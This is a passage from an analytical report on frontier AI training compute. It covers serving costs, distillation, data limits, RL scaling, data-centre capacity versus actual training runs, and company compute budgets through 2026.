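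Smaller models also improved enough to make these prices useful to customers. According to Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins also contributed, so model size accounts for only part of the fall.

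Epoch AI is unsure how much serving costs influenced GPT-5. If these costs had been OpenAI's main concern, it could have trained a very large model and distilled it into a small one.

### Chip memory

The chips that serve a model have to hold its weights and a cache of each ongoing conversation in memory. Generation is fastest when each copy of the model fits inside one server or rack. The table assumes that the weights and the cache each take up half of the memory.

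| Unit | Memory | Largest model at 8 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H200s | 1.1 TB | about 0.6 trillion parameters |
| Server with eight B200s | 1.4 TB | about 0.7 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 14 TB | about 7 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 20 TB | about 10 trillion |

The rack figures come from a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, who used them to guess that OpenAI's Spud has 6–7 trillion parameters. Storing the weights in 4 bits would double every size in the last column.

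This limit affects reasoning models more than others because the cache grows with the length of the text, and RL on hard problems can involve attempts of 10,000 to 50,000 tokens. When the cache runs out of room, each chip can work on fewer attempts at once and spends more time waiting for data.

Memory limits made large models expensive to serve, but companies still served them. GPT-4, at 1.8 trillion parameters, was already too big for one of these eight-chip servers. Grok 4 was even larger, and xAI charged the same price for its output as Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

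For xAI, the hardware limit seems to have reduced the size of the model more than the size of the training run. By one outside calculation, the best model for 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have about 7 trillion parameters, an eighth of them active. That model would barely fit in a GB200 rack, and few of those racks were available in early 2025, so xAI used a record amount of compute to train a smaller model.

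The new racks probably helped OpenAI return to larger base models in 2026. Astra's training on Grace Blackwell chips fits that timing. The timing also fits gw's explanation that OpenAI had finally fixed its pretraining problems, and both explanations could easily be true.

### Distillation and hidden teachers

Distillation can make a flagship model's training compute look low without reducing the total compute its developer used. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, keeps it private, and uses it to train a student with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The student's training run takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. On a chart of released models, the company would appear never to have trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.

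Meta used distillation when it trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's predictions, and Google does something similar for its Flash models. Distillation can also transfer reasoning skills. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* notes that Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, and that Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on examples from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models then needed only a short RL stage. DeepSeek also distilled part of V3's ability from an early version of R1 that it had built on the older V2.5.

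It is harder to tell which closed flagships were distilled from undisclosed larger models. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both probably were, but Amodei later denied this for 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic therefore made one of the best models of 2024 at moderate cost without distilling a larger one, so a small flagship is poor evidence that a company has a larger unreleased model.

GPT-4.5 was an obvious candidate to write training text for GPT-5. Epoch AI considers it plausible that developers use larger models this way to train smaller ones, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether it did so for GPT-5.

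Hidden teacher models also cannot account for all of the missing compute. Training a teacher takes a lot of compute, but the run for Behemoth, the only teacher whose training compute is known, was not especially large. Behemoth, Scout and Maverick together took about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a sixth of what a single record run in April 2025 would have used on the 4x trend.

### Whether text ran short

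The text a run needs grows more slowly than its compute. If developers increase model size and data in proportion, a fivefold increase in compute requires about 2.2 times as many tokens. The table shows how many tokens four runs would need at 20 per active parameter, the rule of thumb for dense models, and at 60, Nesov's revised guess for Claude. The table treats all of the compute as pretraining, so the true requirements are somewhat lower.

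| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 60 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 × 10^25 | 13 trillion | 22 trillion |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 26 trillion | 46 trillion |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 34 trillion | 59 trillion |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 10^27 | 58 trillion | 100 trillion |

By early 2025 Alibaba had collected 36 trillion tokens and Meta had trained Scout on 40 trillion, so a shortage of text did not force OpenAI to keep GPT-5 small. Text was getting scarce at GPT-4.5's scale, especially good text, and that model's developers described having to learn more from limited data. Developers can repeat text or generate more of it, although Epoch AI expects relying on synthetic data to substantially change how models improve with scale. Epoch AI also doubts there is enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4.

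Scarce text matters most in combination with serving costs. The 250-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 80 trillion tokens to use the same training compute as the larger model. If the developer has only 40 trillion, the run stops at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, half the original budget. Serving costs keep N small and the supply of text limits D, so training compute, which is proportional to their product, falls. Together, these causes explain the modest runs of 2024 better than either does alone, although nobody outside the companies knows how much usable text each had.

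Developers can get around this limit with synthetic data. Erdil points out that generating training text with a model puts more compute into each token, so total compute can grow without a larger model or a longer training run. Most of the compute used to generate the text would not appear in Epoch AI's totals.

### How long the saving can last

Reasoning training was cheap at first because developers had only just begun to scale it up. *How far can reasoning models scale?* collects the few early figures:

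| Model | RL compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10^20 | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10^23 | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |

The figure for R1 assumes it generated about 2 trillion tokens. Generating a token and training on it takes 8 FLOP per active parameter, so with 37 billion active parameters the total is 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The two smaller totals are a poor guide to the frontier because both models had first learned from the outputs of stronger reasoning models.

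OpenAI reported that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly refers to the RL stage. Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with the rest of the run by about 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, which was growing about 4x a year at the time. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on RL was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working towards spending hundreds of millions and then billions.

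Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, another hundredfold increase in RL compute would multiply the run's total by about 50.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord is more pessimistic about what such an increase would achieve. Using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute on its answers. At that ratio, a hundredfold increase in RL compute produces only the same gain as a tenfold increase in reasoning length. He concludes that scaling up RL will soon be impractical and that most further gains from reasoning will have to come from longer outputs.

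Ord and Epoch AI agree that the period when developers can improve models with little extra training compute is temporary. Epoch AI expected developers to then return to larger training runs, with more pretraining, more RL or both. If Ord is right, much of the extra compute will instead go into serving models to users, which strengthens the case for small models.

Growth in RL compute has slowed, as it had to. If o1's RL stage was about the size of R1's, o3's used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra was released seventeen months after o3. If RL compute had grown tenfold every four months, it would have reached about 10^29 FLOP by then, a hundred times Astra's reported total. Even if Astra's entire run had been RL, the increase would be about 170-fold, or tenfold every seven to eight months.

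OpenAI did return to larger runs, and Astra's total is nearly five times the current estimate for GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, had described pretraining in 2025 as "just waiting for reasoning" to reach the same slow, steady returns. Josh You had expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. That forecast may still hold, since Astra's total of just under 10^27 includes post-training.

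According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70. Reaching that range will take better or larger pretraining, so OpenAI now has a strong reason to keep pursuing it.

At Anthropic, by contrast, RL did not push most 2026 models past 10^26 FLOP. If nostalgebraist is right that large-scale reasoning training caused Anthropic's faster progress from late 2025, the company made that progress within the same limit. Better algorithms seem to have let Anthropic keep using less training compute for at least a year longer than Epoch AI expected, although Mythos and Fable may be exceptions.

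Developers can also add training compute without making a model more expensive to serve. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov infers from the loss curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining their existing base models, so that later versions are trained on more text than would be optimal for their size. This raises D in the lifetime formula without changing N. Developers still have a strong incentive to do this, since Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them.

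## The gap between the largest clusters and actual training runs

Between July 2025 and September 2026, the record training run did not grow, while the largest data centre more than doubled in computing power. By May 2026, the largest site could have repeated the Grok 4 run in 19 days. Developers also used their chips for experiments and for serving customers, and xAI rented many of its own to Anthropic.

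### What the largest sites could train

Epoch AI tracks the record for a single site, mostly by estimating its power capacity from satellite images, permits and public statements, and then working out how many chips that power could run. Multiplying the chips by their speed and by 90 days gives the largest run each site could complete in that time. For 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

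200,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 40% × 7.78 million seconds = 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The table does the same for most of the steps in the series. The last column divides the possible run by the largest run known at that date.

| Date | Largest site | H100 equivalents | Possible 90-day run (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 6.2 |
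| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.8 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 9.2 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.3 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.9 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 4.2 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 4.7 |
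| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 3.4 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 6.8 |

GPT-6 Astra, trained with about 10^27 FLOP, halved the last ratio to 3.4 in September 2026. Epoch AI has since rated Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which would raise the ratio again to 4.6.

The record for a single site doubled about every seven months, or 3.3x a year. That rate is based on only ten observations. Epoch AI's researchers varied the sizes and dates at random to reflect their uncertainty and got rates from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. Even the lowest of these is faster than the growth in the record training run from Grok 3 to Astra, which was 2.0x a year.

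The gap was smallest in February 2025, when xAI had just trained Grok 3 on the original half of the world's largest cluster. For much of the following year, the largest site was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. At its March 2026 size, the site could have finished a run at Kaplan's limit of 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Most of that year's Claude models stayed under that limit.

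GPT-5's estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute would take about a week on 200,000 H100s, or 32 hours on Colossus 2 at its projected July size. Reinforcement learning (RL) would lengthen both times. If half of GPT-5's operations were RL at 10% utilisation, the H100s would need 18 days instead of a week.

Lee's figure of 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month at Fairwater Atlanta describes the same gap, with an older model as the unit. Those runs total 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the site could have trained roughly one Grok 4 every month. In the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train, the site could have trained about 70 GPT-4s. It would need about 50% utilisation of its 370,000 H100 equivalents to complete 23 runs a month, and at 40% it would complete 18.

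Lee also expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to have enough compute for more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's later series lists the site at 890,000 H100 equivalents from February 2027, with no further expansion, which is enough for about 55 runs a month on Lee's basis. Planned capacity is a poor guide to the size of future runs.

### How much compute each company has

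A single site is only part of what a large developer uses. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five companies had for research, training and serving at the end of 2025. For each company, the table compares a 90-day run using all of that computing power with its largest training run that has a public estimate, counting only models released or previewed by then.

| Company | H100 equivalents (90% interval) | 90-day run on everything (FLOP) | Largest estimated run (FLOP) | Share |
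|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 5.4 × 10^27 | GPT-4.5, 2.1 × 10^26 | 4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 4.9 × 10^27 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 1% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 3.7 × 10^27 | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 | 4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 3.1 × 10^27 | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 | 2% |
| xAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 1.9 × 10^27 | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10^26 | 26% |

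Google's share is surely too low, because nobody outside the company has a good estimate for its later models. Each company also had fewer chips at the time of its run than at the end of 2025, so the true shares at the time were higher. xAI had the least compute of the five but carried out the largest run, which suggests that the size of a run depends more on what else a company needs its chips for than on how many it has.

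OpenAI's stock of chips grew about 4x a year, from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that this roughly matches the 4–5x trend in training runs. OpenAI's total computing power therefore continued to follow the trend after its largest training runs had fallen behind it.

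### Experiments, synthetic data and final runs

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving customers, after using a larger share for R&D in 2024. This split excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them might add about 25% to OpenAI's total, all of it for serving customers, and lower the R&D share to about 40%.

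R&D includes much more than the runs that produce released models. Developers test changes to data, architecture and RL methods at several scales before they commit to a final run, because a mistake at full scale wastes months. A company that tests 500 ideas, each with 2% of the final run's compute, uses ten times as much compute on the tests as on the final run. Developers also use models to write synthetic training data, and they train models that they never release.

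That ratio is close to the one in OpenAI's actual spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs |
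|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The filings gave total R&D compute but not the cost of individual runs, so Denain and Wu converted each published model's estimated FLOP to dollars, using a range of assumed utilisation rates and chip prices. They matched each spending period to models released one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's compute some months before releasing the model.

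MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is somewhat too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed total covers computing it bought from others but not its own servers.

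Data from three companies make it unlikely that OpenAI's 10% was unique to one company in one year, but three are too few to show whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. They may need fewer because they can copy methods that already work or train on a leader's outputs. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. However, Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's.

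These are all shares of spending, and final runs get more computation per dollar because failed jobs, debugging and waiting lower utilisation during experiments. If final runs averaged 40% utilisation and the rest of R&D averaged 20%, a final run that took 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP.

GPT-5's final training run was small relative to OpenAI's total compute. At 40% utilisation, its 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 35 million H100-hours. If OpenAI's stock of chips grew steadily through 2025, it supplied about 8 billion H100-hours that year, and the final run used less than half a percent of that total. Slow RL could easily have doubled or tripled the run's share, but it would still have been under 1.5%.

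### Anthropic's accounts

More recently, Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving Claude's customers.

A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, or 1.6% of that half-year's bill. Ten such runs would make up about 16% of the bill. If half of each run's FLOP were RL at 10% utilisation, the ten would cost $3.5 billion, or about 39%. The filing therefore doesn't show whether final runs are a small or large part of Anthropic's compute, because that depends on how much RL it does and how efficiently.

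Anthropic has also published a snapshot of its R&D compute for one week, 13–20 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of that compute and R&D by AI systems about 12%. Neither figure separates final runs from experiments. The second reflects a use of compute that hardly existed when Epoch AI measured the growth trend. AI agents doing research need chips to run on, and the experiments they launch need additional chips. Anthropic expects these figures to change if developers agree to slow down.

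Josh You puts Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is more than the company spent in the first half of the year and far more than the $433 million it spent in all of 2023.

### The Colossus lease

Some of the largest clusters now serve a different company from the one that built them. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, where xAI had trained Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than its entire compute bill for 2025 and possibly well above the market price. xAI, now part of SpaceX, also rents capacity to Google.

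It is unclear how much of Colossus 2 this takes from xAI. 凤凰网, citing SpaceX's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that the agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 chips. If the total includes those, the other 95,000 or so are at Colossus 2. If those 95,000 are Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, Anthropic has about 240,000 H100 equivalents there, or 16–22% of the site. If all 325,000 are at Colossus 2, Anthropic has more than half of the site.

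The price fits the smaller share better. Together with Colossus 1, the smaller share would give Anthropic about 520,000 H100 equivalents for $15 billion a year, or $3.30 an hour for each. The larger share would lower the hourly price to about $1.55, well below the $1.90 to $2.20 that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4. That would be hard to reconcile with the suspected premium.

xAI also split the capacity it kept among several training runs. In April 2026, when Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, Epoch AI's series put the site at 560,000 H100 equivalents. An even split would give each model 80,000, enough for 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, less than Grok 3 used. The two largest models presumably got more than an equal share.

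### Why a run cannot use a site's full capacity

Large sites open in stages. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 130,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 that December and 510,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI projected a million for November. The roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips reported for GPT-6 Astra are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, which matches the site's full capacity in early 2026, half its capacity in May and a quarter of the capacity projected for November. A developer has to plan a run around the chips that are working when it starts, and the site may have doubled in size by the time the model is released.

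This limit is not absolute. Epoch AI believes that developers can add new chips to a run already in progress if they do the engineering work, and they can also spread a run over several clusters, as Google does. The published capacities and dates are also uncertain. Epoch AI expects its capacity figures for record sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true values, and its dates to be within three months, about 80% of the time.

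A count of H100 equivalents leaves out differences between chips. Anthropic rents Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and software tuned for one kind needs a lot of work to run efficiently on another. Its 1.19 million H100 equivalents are therefore several separate pools. Chips with the same peak speed can also perform differently. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 sold in China, has the same nominal peak speed but slower links to memory and other chips, so Denain and Wu assumed lower utilisation for it.

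Epoch AI defines an H100 equivalent by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The 90-day figures above assume that 16-bit arithmetic runs at half that speed, as it does on an H100. Nvidia's coming Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, as Vladimir Nesov notes in backslashN's thread, so a Rubin cluster rated at a million H100 equivalents would do about 45% as much 16-bit training as a million H100s. Developers will have to train in 8 bits to use the full rated speed of these clusters.

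### How long a run can usefully last

Since 2020, longer runs have let developers get more compute out of the same chips, with the length of frontier runs growing about 1.4x a year. The practical limit of about nine months follows from a simple trade-off. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting T years earlier gives it T years of chip time, but commits it to hardware and methods that are T years older at the finish. If hardware and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, the value of the run is proportional to:

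T × g^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1/ln(g). Epoch AI uses median rates of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for the computing power a dollar buys, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, the 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The best length for a training run depends mostly on the speed of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. It is under six months at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found, and more than a year at the 1.9x yearly rate that Patel and Han found for pretraining. Rising budgets could also shorten it, since a developer that waits can afford more chips, but Epoch AI expects this to matter less now that companies can add chips mid-run.

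If the trend since 2020 continues, run length would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The record runs appear to have lasted only two to four months, so their developers could have trained for longer. Nine months of training on the 760,000 H100 equivalents of May 2026 would use 7.0 × 10^27 FLOP, seven times Astra's total. But that run would not finish until February 2027, post-training might still follow, and the company could not use its largest site for anything else in the meantime.

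### Whether the next run could be much larger

OpenAI's budget gives a rough idea of what a sudden jump would require. Epoch AI reports that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half went to R&D, as in 2025, and a tenth of that went to final runs, as in 2024, OpenAI had $2.5 billion for final runs. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that pays for 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. This is enough for Astra and some smaller models, so OpenAI could set the record without giving final runs a larger share of its spending than before.

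Returning to the 4x trend line in December 2026 would have taken 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP and cost about $5.2 billion. That is 21% of the assumed R&D budget, slightly less than MiniMax's share for final runs. OpenAI could have afforded it by cutting back on experiments, but it would have risked a lot on one run.

Jumps of this kind have happened before. Grok 3 raised the record sevenfold within six months of Colossus 1 coming online, and Astra doubled it while using a modest part of OpenAI's chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang mentioned 400,000 GPUs for Astra's successor. If those are Blackwell chips, they would be equivalent to about a million H100s, which is all of Abilene at its projected November size. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would require about 490,000 H100 equivalents for 90 days, or 41% of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic's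 stated reason for delaying that run was to work on alignment and security, not a shortage of chips.

AI companies do not have chips to spare. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) judged that even nearly $700 billion of yearly capital spending by the largest cloud companies was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic probably has no idle clusters of its own, since it is renting a rival's at a premium.

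Better efficiency has not freed much capacity either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while computing power grew 2.6x, so each unit of compute can now serve many more agents. But Axios found that total spending kept rising because usage grew faster than the savings.

Serving and experiments explain why final training runs are small compared with the clusters, but the gap widens only if these uses take a larger share of a company's chips every year. If final runs kept a constant share, they would grow as fast as the company's stock of chips, which grows about 4x a year at OpenAI. The share for serving and experiments seems to have grown in 2025, when serving rose to half of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's largest run grew about 2.8x a year from GPT-4.5 to Astra, so its share probably fell, though not dramatically.

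That share may keep falling, but this depends on customer demand. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that Anthropic has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute and needs its revenue to grow to a similar size. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled between early 2026 and the second quarter, when it reached $11.6 billion, but rose only about 45% in the third, to a reported $16.8 billion. If demand falls short of the commitments, Anthropic will have to pay for chips that its customers don't need, and a larger training run would be an obvious use for them.

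A large jump therefore seems more likely than steady growth. It is most likely soon after a big new site opens, before customers and experiments have filled it, and would probably be to a few times Astra's size. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and 90 days on all of Colossus 2 would give 3.4 × 10^27 to 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Anything much larger before then would need several sites or a longer run. Meta's Hyperion, projected to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, could complete 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days.

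Developers also cannot keep adding chips at the present rate for many years. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's chip supply. Sustaining 4x yearly growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending each year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.
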